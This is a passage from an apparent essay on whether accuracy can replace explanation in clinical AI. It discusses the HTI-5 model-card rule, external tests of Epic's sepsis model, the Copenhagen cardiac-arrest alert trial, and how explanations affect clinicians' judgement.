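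Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and that some said the cards' real readers were the hospital teams who buy and oversee these tools. The American Hospital Association asked the office to keep the criterion unchanged, according to the summary of its letter in TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels and argued that they show whether a tool could produce biased results, for instance by indicating which patients the training data reflect.

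The commenters have the better argument. A purchasing committee has time to read about training data, even if a nurse on a night shift does not, and the European expert group's alternatives to explanation were never mainly for that nurse. A standard list also saves each hospital from working out what to ask. ONC's point about FDA is weaker than it looks, because many decision support tools fall outside FDA's device review. Nonalgorithmic observes that the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal minimum left for those tools.

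Suppliers may keep publishing the cards voluntarily, and ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule, as The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports. For now, a hospital that wants the information has to negotiate for it. Nonalgorithmic suggests writing the 31 attributes into the purchase contract and requiring them again with every update. A hospital with enough bargaining power should ask for more than the old rule required, including the code that defines the predicted outcome, notice before any change to the model, and a working copy of each version that its staff have used on patients. Small hospitals are less likely to get these terms.

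## Accuracy: whether proven performance can replace explanation

A hospital that gets neither an explanation nor the supplier's documents can still count how often a system's predictions come true. Some writers think a good enough record makes explanations unnecessary.

A prediction is correct if it matches what happens to the patient. A model is accurate if its predictions match often, or closely, across many patients. A prediction is explained if somebody can reconstruct the reasons for it. Any of these can occur without the others. Suppose the invented formula gives the 80-year-old a 50% risk only because the laboratory mixed up two blood samples, and the patient then needs intensive care after an unrelated fall. The ward's alert was correct by luck, even though anyone can explain why the formula produced it.

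Whether a model counts as accurate also depends on the measure. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found sepsis in about 3% of 227,091 hospital visits. A program that never gave an alert would have been correct for about 97% of those visits, but useless because it would have missed every case of sepsis.

### The argument that accuracy is enough

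The argument runs as follows:

1. Clinicians may act on whatever reliably helps patients.
2. They already do so with treatments whose mechanism nobody knows.
3. Trials can show that a model reliably helps.
4. So clinicians may use a proven model without an explanation of its predictions.

Blackman and Veerapen identify the philosopher Alex John London as the leading figure on this side of the debate. In 2019, London contrasted medicine with structural engineering. An engineer can work out from well-understood causes why a bridge will stand. Doctors seldom have such knowledge, and London thinks the results of careful tests are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain them. For example, surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed that the theory was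 false.

London also points out that a less accurate model, chosen because people can understand it, will miss more disease or send more healthy people for needless tests. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless there is good reason to expect benefits that outweigh these harms.

London recommends that regulators limit even an accurate model to the specific tasks on which it has been tested, and Pierce and colleagues agree. He answers the asthma example the same way, arguing that the predictions were correct under the usual care and that the mistake would have been to use them to decide who got that care. He adds that readable models can encourage this mistake, because people take the associations they see for causes. He describes this danger fairly, but people found the asthma pattern because of a readable rule.

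Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend computational reliabilism, the view that a doctor can be justified in believing a model's output because a reliable process produced it. *From understanding to justifying* applies this view to forensic evidence and describes the signs of reliability as good methods, standards, metrics and practices for designing, using and maintaining the model. On this view, occasional errors are acceptable if the model is reliable overall.

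Durán and Jongsma doubt that added explanations could give a better reason to believe a model's output. The program that draws a heat map is also an algorithm that nobody can fully follow, so the doctor would need a reason to trust that program too. This objection is weaker where someone can check the explanation by rerunning the model, for instance with the lactate value set to normal, and it doesn't apply to a formula short enough to read.

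Their conclusion is also more modest than step 4. Reliability can justify believing a result, but deciding what to do about it takes further deliberation. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) give the example of a doctor who has good reason to believe an algorithm's diagnosis of cancer but still doesn't know whether chemotherapy is right for the patient.

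Pierce and colleagues give different answers for today's patients and future ones. A doctor in a busy intensive care unit needs to know how accurate a recommendation is, and she is justified in using a system that is more accurate than any other tool she has, even if the ideas behind it turn out to be wrong. Sailors who ate citrus fruit to prevent scurvy benefited long before anyone knew why it worked. (Pierce and colleagues count knowledge of a system's accuracy as part of its explainability, which is a wider use of the word than the one here.)

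They think medicine also needs to understand causes to help future patients. An association that holds in one hospital can fail in another, and knowing the mechanism can show why some patients respond to a treatment and others don't. They therefore accept accuracy as sufficient for now, as long as the search for causes continues. That search mostly involves medical research rather than explaining models.

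### From accurate predictions to better care

A model that predicts reliably doesn't necessarily help the people who use it. Hildt describes a black box that detected more cardiac arrests in emergency calls than dispatchers did, but its alerts did not significantly increase the number that dispatchers recognised. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* notes that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. The black box's extra accuracy has no benefit if they ignore its output.

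Clinicians also have to combine a prediction with what they already know. Among the University of Michigan visits that Wong and colleagues analysed, 4.1% involved sepsis. At a threshold that identified 60% of the cases, 13% of the flagged patients had it. A doctor with these figures can treat the flag as an imperfect test result that roughly triples the chance of sepsis but still leaves it fairly low.

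But this calculation assumes that she knows nothing else about the patient. Suppose she already suspects sepsis because of a high lactate, and the score is high mainly because of the same lactate. The flag then adds little new information, and if she counts it as a second piece of evidence, she will become too confident. She could find out whether this has happened from a true account of which inputs raised the score, but not from the model's overall accuracy.

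There is some evidence that this matters in practice. Dutta and colleagues tested the newer Epic sepsis model on 198,494 hospital visits. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, was 0.89. When they counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, the AUC fell to 0.75. It did not fall when they used orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics as the cut-off, so the result depends on which order is treated as the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis.

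### Aspirin, lithium and software

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they still don't know exactly how lithium stabilises mood. These examples show that doctors may reasonably use a treatment without knowing its mechanism. Plausible mechanisms have also misled doctors, as in the case of dopamine. Blackman and Veerapen cite drugs that suppress irregular heart rhythms. Doctors gave these drugs to patients after heart attacks, and the drugs increased deaths from the rhythms they were meant to prevent.

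Such cases are good evidence that a theory can't replace a trial. But even after a trial, an explanation could help clinicians judge things the trial may not show, such as whether a particular patient is an exception.

Véliz and colleagues reply that aspirin's mechanism, unlike many algorithms, stays the same. A hospital could stop its model from changing, but the conditions around it would still change. In one of their examples, a toxic factory raises the risk of severe cancer in one postcode, and an algorithm learns, correctly at first, to diagnose severe cancer there when a scan is unclear. If the factory shuts down five years later and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may overdiagnose people who live there, although nobody has altered it. Changing conditions can affect drugs too, as when bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. Still, a doctor who knew that the algorithm used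 postcodes would have a reason to recheck it when the factory closed.

Véliz and colleagues also point out that how algorithms work depends on people, whereas how aspirin works is a fact of nature that nobody could have made easier to understand. A developer can often choose a readable model or let users change the inputs, so not knowing how software works is harder to excuse when those choices would be easy to make.

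Another critic, quoted by Blackman and Veerapen, argues that doctors who prescribe lithium at least know which factors they are weighing, so they might decide against it for a patient whose age or ethnic group was rare in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can also compare a patient with a black box's training data. This is a good answer if the supplier discloses who was in the data, but then the doctor is relying on transparency as well as accuracy.

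Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, takes a stricter view, arguing that even a reliable black box would erode care because doctors could not explain their decisions to patients. He allows two exceptions: patients in dire straits, and systems that work like a spellchecker, whose suggestions the doctor can confirm independently. A radiologist can confirm a suspected fracture by looking at the image again, but a doctor has no similar way to confirm a 50% risk of transfer to intensive care. Chan's rule would therefore exclude many risk scores that hospitals now use.

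### External tests of the Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside studies found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Chance performance is an AUC of 0.5, so the model did slightly worse than chance in at least one setting.

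Wong and colleagues suggest that one reason may have been the model's use of antibiotics as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model that relies on these orders can look accurate while flagging cases doctors have already noticed. Anyone who saw a list of the inputs could have raised this concern before any hospital tested the model.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It adds up the outputs of many decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions at four US health systems, all of which had tuned the new one.

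| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Form | logistic regression | many decision trees added together |
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value when catching 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version was better at every site, and its AUCs were consistent with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had found in its own tests. This supports London's argument, because a model that is harder to read replaced a simpler one and made better predictions. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of readability, though, since Epic also changed how it built the model and allowed local tuning.

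The results also show how poorly a test in one hospital can transfer to another. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would need a threshold score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta would need 37. Michigan would miss more cases if it used Emory's threshold. Epic also advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count isn't back yet. Wong and colleagues therefore had to exclude the 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases that began during that time.

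False alarms are still common. If staff responded to every score above the threshold, they would need to evaluate 21 to 35 such scores to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the first.

None of this shows that the model helps patients. Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure deaths or other outcomes, and they call for research on mortality. Step 3 is correct that trials can show that a model helps, but nobody has done such a trial for this model, so a hospital can't rely on that evidence.

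Comparing predictions with later events can also miss harms. If surgeons remove a tumour that would never have caused trouble, the patient does well and the case looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials can reveal such overtreatment. *When black box algorithms are (not) appropriate* (Rodu and Baiocchi, 2023) calls judging algorithms by their results "outcome reasoning" and argues that it is unsuitable for a large class of prediction problems.

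### A model that recognised the X-ray machine

The Mount Sinai model, which had learned to recognise the X-ray machine used for intensive care patients, shows how a shortcut can pass a test. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are at high risk. It X-rays its 100 intensive care patients, 80 of whom are at high risk, on one machine and everyone else on another. A program that flags every image from the intensive care machine will catch 80% of the high-risk patients, and 80% of its flags will be right. It will do equally well on new patients from the same hospital.

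In a similar hospital without that machine, the program flags nobody, so it misses every high-risk patient even though it is still right about 90% of patients.

A test at the second hospital would reveal the failure but not its cause. The explanation methods that Amann and colleagues recommend might show the cause. A heat map could help if it highlighted a label in the corner of the image, but it would probably be less useful if the machine gave the whole image a slightly different contrast. Developers therefore still need the outside test, even when the explanations look sensible.

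A model that has learned nothing improper can also fail in a new setting. Blackman and Veerapen cite a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that did better than specialists during development. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting left it unable to grade many of the images, a problem that explanations of its earlier predictions would not have revealed.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a model is correct for 96% of 900 patients and for 70% of another 100. It is correct for 864 + 70 = 934 patients, or 93.4% overall. The smaller group contains a tenth of the patients and 30 of the 66 errors.

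Now suppose the hospital could instead use a readable model that is correct for 92% of both groups.

| | Errors among the 900 | Errors among the 100 | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black box | 36 | 30 | 93.4% |
| Readable model | 72 | 8 | 92.0% |
| Black box for the 900, readable model for the 100 | 36 | 8 | 95.6% |

A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would choose the black box for everyone, and the smaller group would suffer almost four times as many errors as it would with the other model. Testing both models on each group would reveal this without explaining any predictions, and the hospital could then use each model where it works best.

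But somebody has to think of testing the smaller group, the records have to show who belongs to it, and the test has to include enough of its patients. With only ten, there would be about a 15% chance that the model got nine or ten of them right, in which case the problem would probably go unnoticed.

An explanation might reveal a group that nobody had thought to test. Suppose the 100 patients take beta-blockers, which can keep the heart rate down even when someone is very ill, and the model treats a normal heart rate as reassuring. A doctor who reads "normal heart rate lowered this patient's risk" and knows the patient takes beta-blockers has reason to doubt the prediction, even for the first such patient she sees. Someone would still have to run the subgroup test to find out that the model is right for only 70% of these patients. If the errors came from a faulty heart monitor, the explanation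 would not reveal the fault, just as it did not reveal the swapped blood samples.

Dutta and colleagues found such a gap. The sepsis model's AUC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted to hospital through the emergency department. About two-thirds of all visits were by people whom the emergency department sent home. Very few of them had sepsis, and they are easier to distinguish from the seriously ill. It is harder to tell which admitted patients have sepsis, and these are the patients ward doctors see.

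Hospitals often look for gaps in accuracy by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Wong and colleagues checked for these and found no major differences beyond those explained by how common sepsis was in each group. A hospital that checked only these categories could easily miss a gap that depends on how patients were admitted.

Even within the larger group, the model is wrong about 36 patients, and the 96% figure doesn't help a doctor recognise them. Pierce and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy can justify using a system for a whole group but can't identify the system's mistakes about an individual.

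### The ethical case for explanation

Amann and colleagues argued in 2020 that explainability is ethically necessary. They used four widely accepted principles of medical ethics:

- **Autonomy**, the patient's right to decide. A system designed to maximise survival may not suit someone who cares more about avoiding suffering, and an opaque system leaves it unclear whose priorities it reflects.
- **Beneficence**, the duty to do good. Doctors need to adapt a recommendation to the patient in front of them. If they disagree with a black box, they can't tell who is right, and may follow it simply to protect themselves from blame.
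- **Non-maleficence**, the duty not to harm. Doctors need some means of catching the system's mistakes about individuals.
- **Justice**. Explanations can help people find and correct bias against particular groups.

In response to the aspirin argument, they agree that medicine often relies on experience without understanding, but say this is no excuse for doing without an explanation when one is possible. In their discussion of the law, they accept performance alone where explainability can't be provided.

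That exception weakens the claim that explainability is *necessary*, because the dispute is largely about models that nobody can explain well. The case for requiring explainability therefore depends on how good the available explanations are. An explanation that misdescribes the model could make it harder for a doctor to catch the model's mistakes. Patient autonomy may not require an explanation of the model either, since a patient could learn that a system aims at survival from a plain statement of its purpose.

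Blackman and Veerapen examined such arguments in a 2025 review of 34 publications and found no consensus and no trend towards one. They conclude that the arguments make a compelling case against black boxes that decide *autonomously*, but not against those that advise a clinician. They say many authors wrongly assume that a doctor who uses an unexplained prediction must obey it or ignore everything else she knows.

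They compare black boxes with clinical guidelines. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone, yet doctors weigh them against other information and sometimes depart from them. They also compare black boxes with idiopathic diagnoses, where the cause is unknown, and with diagnoses that doctors reach by ruling out the alternatives. They cite an estimate that up to two-thirds of patients have at least one symptom that is never explained biomedically.

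The comparison with guidelines is useful, but the one with diagnoses confuses the cause of a disease with the reasoning behind a diagnosis. A doctor who diagnoses by exclusion may not know what causes the disease, but she can say which alternatives she considered and which tests ruled them out. A black box provides no such account of how it reached its output.

Blackman and Veerapen also argue mathematically that if developers may choose only from explainable models, the best one available can't be better than the best of all possible models, and may be worse. This is correct, but hospitals choose among models that people have actually built, and being able to read a model can help its developers improve it. The argument also concerns the model alone, while patients are affected by what the clinician and the model do together.

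*“Just” accuracy?* raises another objection to relying on accuracy, arguing that fair procedures for allocating scarce medical resources require explainability. If two patients need the last intensive care bed, the one refused it may be owed a reason, even if the ranking is very accurate. Blackman and Veerapen reply that patients can still question the human who makes the final decision. That works only if this person has reasons of their own, and a coordinator who follows the ranking because it is usually right has no other reason to give the patient.

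If a trial has shown that a system helps patients, and local tests show that it works for the hospital's main patient groups, a doctor can reasonably use its predictions as one piece of evidence without an explanation. It would be wrong to withhold such a system just because its predictions are hard to explain. But performance figures are not enough for a developer who has to repair the model, a doctor who suspects that her patient is an exception, or someone who has to justify refusing care.

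### Whether software faces a double standard

London argues that doctors' judgment is also opaque. When doctors adjust a treatment for a patient's age or other illnesses, they often go beyond the evidence, and it may be unclear what information they used or whether an equally qualified colleague would agree. If patients accept this from doctors, it seems inconsistent to demand reasons for software's output.

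*The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) suggests that people are under the illusion that they understand human decisions better than algorithmic ones. London writes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability at diagnosis and prediction and undervalue statistical methods.

Rejecting a black box simply because nobody can see inside it, while accepting a less accurate doctor whose reasoning is just as hidden, would be a double standard. So would requiring a complete causal account from software when doctors seldom have one.

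Different requirements can still be reasonable, because doctors and software differ in what they can provide and in the harm they can do. A doctor's stated reasons may not match how she reached a judgment, but a colleague can ask whether she considered the patient's beta-blockers, and she can change her mind. Most risk scores can't be questioned this way. But a hospital can rerun a model with one input changed, which it can't do with a doctor, so it is fair to ask suppliers to make that possible. A flaw in a widely sold model can also affect patients in hundreds of hospitals, while one doctor's blind spot affects her own patients.

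## Decision support: the Copenhagen emergency-call system

A clinical decision support system is supposed to leave the decision to the clinician. That is hard if the system detects more cases than she does and gives no reasons, because she may have little basis for following or ignoring it. In autumn 2020, Copenhagen's emergency medical service put such a system into routine use to monitor emergency calls and alert the dispatcher to possible cardiac arrests.

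In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood, and the chance of survival falls by about 10% with every minute without resuscitation. The patient is unconscious, so someone else has to call. A dispatcher who recognises the arrest can send an ambulance and a doctor, and talk the caller through chest compressions. But arrests account for less than 1% of calls, each dispatcher gets only 10 to 20 a year, and dispatchers had been missing about a quarter of arrests.

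### From speech to alert

A Danish company, Corti, built the software using recordings of past calls. A neural network turns the conversation into text, and a classifier uses the text to estimate the probability that the patient is in cardiac arrest. The software updates this estimate every second. If the estimate passes a set threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen.

In an example from *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021), the estimate rises if the caller confirms that the patient is unconscious and again if the caller mentions blue lips. The two together set off the alert. An earlier version of the system also used background sounds, such as the gasping that can follow an arrest, but passing buses and scraping chairs caused false alarms, so the developers restricted the system to words.

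Dispatchers who saw an alert had instructions to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. They could then dismiss the alert or send the ambulance and doctor. The screen did not show which words had triggered the alert or how high the estimate was. The software was a black box in both of Rudin's senses, since it used neural networks and the company kept the details secret.

### The two studies

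Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, ran the software on recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, including 918 about cardiac arrests. Its sensitivity, the share of arrests it recognised, was 84.1%, compared with 72.5% for the dispatchers who had taken the calls. It detected 117 arrests that the dispatchers had missed, and missed 10 that they had recognised. Its median time to recognition was 44 seconds, compared with 54 for the dispatchers. Its specificity, the share of other calls it correctly did not flag, was slightly lower, at 97.3% compared with 98.8%.

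The earlier study used old recordings, so no dispatcher saw an alert. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial on live calls. The software processed 169,049 calls over 16 months. When it flagged a possible cardiac arrest, a random number generator determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. The main analysis covered 654 of these flagged calls, in which a national registry later confirmed an arrest.

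Dispatchers recognised the arrest in 296 of the 318 calls with a visible alert (93.1%) and in 304 of the 336 calls with a hidden one (90.5%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.15). Visible alerts did not make recognition faster either, and dispatchers gave instructions for chest compressions about equally often in both groups (64.8% and 61.9%).

Yet the software had again been better than the dispatchers at recognizing cardiac arrests. Across all the calls it processed, its sensitivity was 85.0%, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers, though its specificity was lower, at 97.4% compared with 99.6%.

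### True and false alerts in 10,000 calls

Of the 169,049 calls, 1,110 were about arrests that counted in this comparison, or about 66 in every 10,000. Per 10,000 calls, the software would detect 85.0% of those 66, or about 56, and wrongly flag 2.6% of the other 9,934, or about 258. The same calculation with the dispatchers' own rates gives their figures.

| Per 10,000 calls | Arrests recognised | Arrests missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
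| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 56 | 10 | 258 | 18% |
| Dispatchers | 51 | 15 | 40 | 56% |

More than four in five alerts are therefore false, even though the software raises no alert on over 97% of ordinary calls. There are about 150 ordinary calls for every arrest, so even a small error rate produces far more false alerts than true ones. Dispatchers would probably see slightly more alerts than the table shows, because the software flagged 5,847 calls in the trial, or about 346 per 10,000.

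The false alarms are less of a problem than they look, because many of the patients needed an urgent response anyway. Blomberg and colleagues estimated that acting on every alert in the trial would have meant 1,519 more ambulances, an increase of 2.7%, and 54 more recognised arrests, or about 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest recognised. Fewer than 10% of people who have a cardiac arrest outside hospital survive, so there would have been fewer than 54 extra survivors.

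### Why the alerts made so little difference

The trial left little room for alerts to improve recognition. It compared only arrests that the software had flagged, and dispatchers who saw no alert already recognised 90.5% of those, well above their overall rate of 77.5%. The software mostly flagged arrests that dispatchers recognised without its help. Even if dispatchers had followed every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 percentage points, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10. A standard calculation from the published counts gives a range for the true effect from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

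Dispatchers also improved little where they had room to improve. They missed 22 of the 318 arrests with a visible alert, compared with about 30 expected at the control group's rate. On average they recognised an arrest 20 seconds after a visible alert and 22 seconds after a hidden one. Blomberg and colleagues mention that the same dispatchers handled both kinds of call, so they may have learned from the visible alerts and then done better without them. This would make the alerts look less useful than they were.

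The trial did not establish why dispatchers disregarded alerts. Blomberg and colleagues suggest that better training and fewer false alarms might help. Zicari and colleagues, who assessed the system using the European expert group's guidelines, list several hypotheses that still need checking: dispatchers may not have trusted the alerts, may have grown tired of them, or may have reacted badly to how the alert looked or how the trial's researchers introduced it. In 2022, Amann and colleagues, including Blomberg and Christensen, who had worked on both studies, also suspected a lack of trust. They thought the false alarms and the absence of reasons for the alerts could both have contributed to it. But as Hildt noted in 2025, no empirical study had investigated the dispatchers' reasons. The trial compared alerts with no alerts, so it provides no evidence about whether an alert with an explanation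 would have worked better than one without.

Dispatchers also had good reason to be sceptical, because when the software suspected an arrest and they did not, they were nearly always right. In the control group, 2,161 of the hidden alerts were false, and 32 were for arrests that the dispatcher missed. By these counts, the software was right in about one in 70 such disagreements. The true rate is somewhat higher, because dispatchers must also have wrongly suspected an arrest in some of the 2,161 calls.

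### The system with and without explanations

Amann and colleagues imagine two ways of developing the system further. In the first, it remains a black box, and only excellent results in randomised trials can justify using it widely. The developers would have to show that it works for every dialect and accent in Denmark, or make it withhold a prediction when it can't recognise the speech, because dispatchers would have no other protection against its mistakes.

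A trial can show a benefit only if dispatchers act on the alerts, but they have little reason to act on them until a trial has shown a benefit. Amann and colleagues propose teaching dispatchers beforehand how the software works, what its error rates mean in practice and how to respond to an alert.

In the second scenario, the developers add explanations. A method such as LIME could highlight the words that contributed most to an alert. Suppose a caller says that her husband is "sort of snoring", and the dispatcher takes this to mean that he is breathing. After an alert with no explanation, the dispatcher asks whether he is breathing and gets another yes. If the screen highlights "snoring", she may realise that he could be gasping and ask the caller to describe the breaths. Or, having heard the call herself, she may see that the software transcribed a word wrongly.

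Amann and colleagues think such explanations would help dispatchers use the system confidently if the explanations were accurate and quick to understand. The developers would have to test both qualities, dispatchers might need special training to use the explanations, and the system would still need a clinical trial. The benefits in this scenario are predictions, since nobody had built that version of the system.

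### Support or control

Amann and colleagues then use a distinction from Germany's Data Ethics Commission (2019), which the federal government had set up the year before:

- In an *algorithm-based* decision, a person decides with support from the system.
- In an *algorithm-driven* decision, a person still decides, but the system greatly reduces the options.
- In an *algorithm-determined* decision, no person intervenes.

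Amann and colleagues classify the Copenhagen system, which gives no explanations, as closest to algorithm-driven. A dispatcher who disagrees with an alert has no information to help her decide whether to follow it. With well-validated explanations, she could judge each alert, and her decision would be algorithm-based. They conclude that for some tools, explainability determines whether they are decision *support* systems at all.

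Calling a product "decision support" doesn't make it so. If a hospital expects clinicians to follow a recommendation they can't assess, the clinicians are deciding very little. But this argument fits the Copenhagen system less well. The alerts hardly changed what dispatchers did, so it is odd to say that the software drove their decisions. Dispatchers could also ask the caller again about consciousness and breathing, so they weren't limited to obeying or ignoring the alert. The answers would give them new evidence about the patient, even if not about the software.

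Explanations don't guarantee control either. The Data Ethics Commission treats AI as only one kind of algorithmic system, and a readable rule can determine a decision just as much as a neural network can. If the emergency service required dispatchers to obey every alert, highlighting the caller's words would let them understand an alert but not refuse to follow it. Whether a tool supports a decision therefore depends on what the person is free to do and what other evidence she has, as well as on the reasons she receives.

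### Time, obedience and confidence estimates

An explanation also takes time to read. In the trial, the software was about 20 seconds ahead of the dispatchers on average, and a dispatcher has to keep talking to the caller while she looks at the screen. If she needs ten seconds to make sense of a list of highlighted phrases, half the advantage is gone. One or two words might be quick enough, but such a short explanation could easily leave out something important. Bare alerts are risky under time pressure too, since, as *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* notes, it makes people more likely to follow wrong advice. (US rules on decision support software also take time pressure into account.)

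The service could avoid the problem by telling dispatchers to act on every alert. Amann and colleagues acknowledge that patients might do best if dispatchers followed the software in most cases and watched only for gross errors. Zicari and colleagues raise the possibility that letting dispatchers ignore alerts leads to avoidable deaths. Acting on every alert could be justified even though most are false, because missing an arrest is much worse than sending an unnecessary ambulance. A service might reasonably accept 28 extra journeys to recognise one more arrest if it had ambulances to spare, but perhaps not if it was short of them, since another patient could be waiting.

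Requiring dispatchers to act on the alerts would be a policy decision about ambulances, and managers could make it from the trial's figures without explaining individual alerts. It would also be more honest than asking dispatchers to use their judgment while expecting them to comply. But the advice in the 2019 study was not to let the software send ambulances by itself, and this rule would come close to doing that. Dispatchers should at least not be blamed for false alarms that the rule requires them to act on.

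A confidence estimate might be a better compromise. The software already calculates a probability every second, but dispatchers see only whether it has passed the threshold. Suppose that 40 of the 314 alerts in 10,000 calls came with an estimate of about 70% and the other 274 with an estimate of about 10%. If the estimates were accurate, each group would contain about 27 or 28 real arrests. A dispatcher could send help at once for the first group and ask more questions for the second. The estimate would help her decide without explaining why the software produced it, so explainability isn't the only way to turn an alert into decision support.

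This would work only if the estimates matched how often arrests occur. Amann and colleagues warn that neural networks can be highly confident when they are wrong. In Copenhagen, the software missed more arrests when callers spoke a language other than Danish or had a strong dialect, and its estimates could be unreliable for the same calls. A dispatcher also can't tell from a number whether the software has detected something new or is relying on the blue lips she has already taken into account. She could tell from a highlighted phrase, if the explanation were faithful.

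### When a clinician and an opaque system disagree

The dispatcher's predicament is an example of a wider problem. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) discusses a case imagined by Grote and Berens (2020), in which a dermatologist diagnoses one skin disease and an algorithm diagnoses another with similar confidence. If a colleague disagreed with her, she could ask for reasons and find out whether one of them had overlooked something. She can't do this with an opaque algorithm, so she doesn't know how much weight to give its answer. Grote and Berens think deferring to it would seem reasonable, because its developers probably trained and tested it on the judgments of several experts, but they recognise that she can't check whether it deserves deference in this particular case.

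One could try to settle such disagreements by combining the two opinions, but giving them equal weight makes sense only if they are equally good. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a "peer model" that weights them equally by adding the clinician's and the algorithm's probabilities for each diagnosis and rescaling the totals. If a dispatcher estimated a 10% chance of an arrest and the software estimated 70%, the result would be 40%. The Copenhagen software misses fewer arrests than dispatchers do but raises many more false alarms, so neither is better in every respect. Averaging would also keep half the effect of a misheard word, which the dispatcher would disregard completely if she knew about it.

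Pozzi and colleagues criticise general rules for deciding whose judgment to follow when a clinician and software disagree. Always deferring to the software can lead to over-reliance and neglects what the clinician learns from the patient. Guidelines that let clinicians overrule the software seldom specify when they should. Asking a second clinician, as Kempt and Nagel propose, may take too long in an emergency. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a case in which software recommends a full course of blood thinners for a small clot in the lung, but the doctor, worried about bleeding, prefers only to monitor the patient. The disagreement might lead her to reconsider and choose a shorter course.

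Dispatchers can take a similar middle course by sending an ambulance as a precaution and continuing to question the caller before chest compressions begin. Nobody has to decide whether the software or the dispatcher has more authority. A bare alert is enough for this, although a reason could help the dispatcher choose a better question. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning dispatchers to see a bare alert, an alert with a probability, or an alert with the words that triggered it, then comparing how many cardiac arrests each group recognises and how many ambulances it sends unnecessarily.

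## Understanding: whether explanations help clinicians judge predictions

A doctor can find an explanation clear, trust the system more because of it and follow the system's advice, yet not know what it would have predicted for a slightly different patient. Researchers have measured clarity, trust, reliance on advice and the ability to anticipate predictions under names such as "understanding" and "usefulness", which is one reason their results seem to conflict. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examines 82 user studies and notes that the field has no consensus on what to measure.

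### Five outcomes that are easy to confuse

Suppose Model A, one of the two hypothetical black boxes, predicts a 70% risk that a patient will be transferred to intensive care, and a doctor sees this prediction with its SHAP scores for fast breathing and high lactate. Researchers could use five tests to find out how the scores affected the doctor.

Researchers could ask clinicians whether they feel informed. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular staff strongly supported SHAP charts, and many said the charts matched their clinical experience, but one clinician said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is". *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tested two attribution methods on members of the public and medical students, and found that the choice of text or chart often had more effect than the content on how well people thought they had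 understood. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 ophthalmologists often thought they understood AI outputs better than they did.

Researchers could ask clinicians whether they trust the system. Four of seven imaging studies in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* linked explanations to greater trust. But more trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, cites studies in which explanations of incorrect advice lowered clinicians' trust, which is the desired result.

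They could measure whether she follows the advice. A common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

If a clinician first put the risk at 40%, then saw the model's prediction of 70% and settled on 55%, the weight she gave the model's prediction is (40 − 55) / (40 − 70) = 0.5. The formula doesn't include the patient's true condition, so it gives the same result whether or not she was right to change her estimate.

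They could ask her to predict the model's output, for instance the risk it would give this patient with normal lactate. She couldn't work this out from the SHAP scores alone, because Models A and B have the same scores but give different risks.

Researchers could also show a clinician a mix of right and wrong advice and count how often she accepts the right advice and rejects the wrong.

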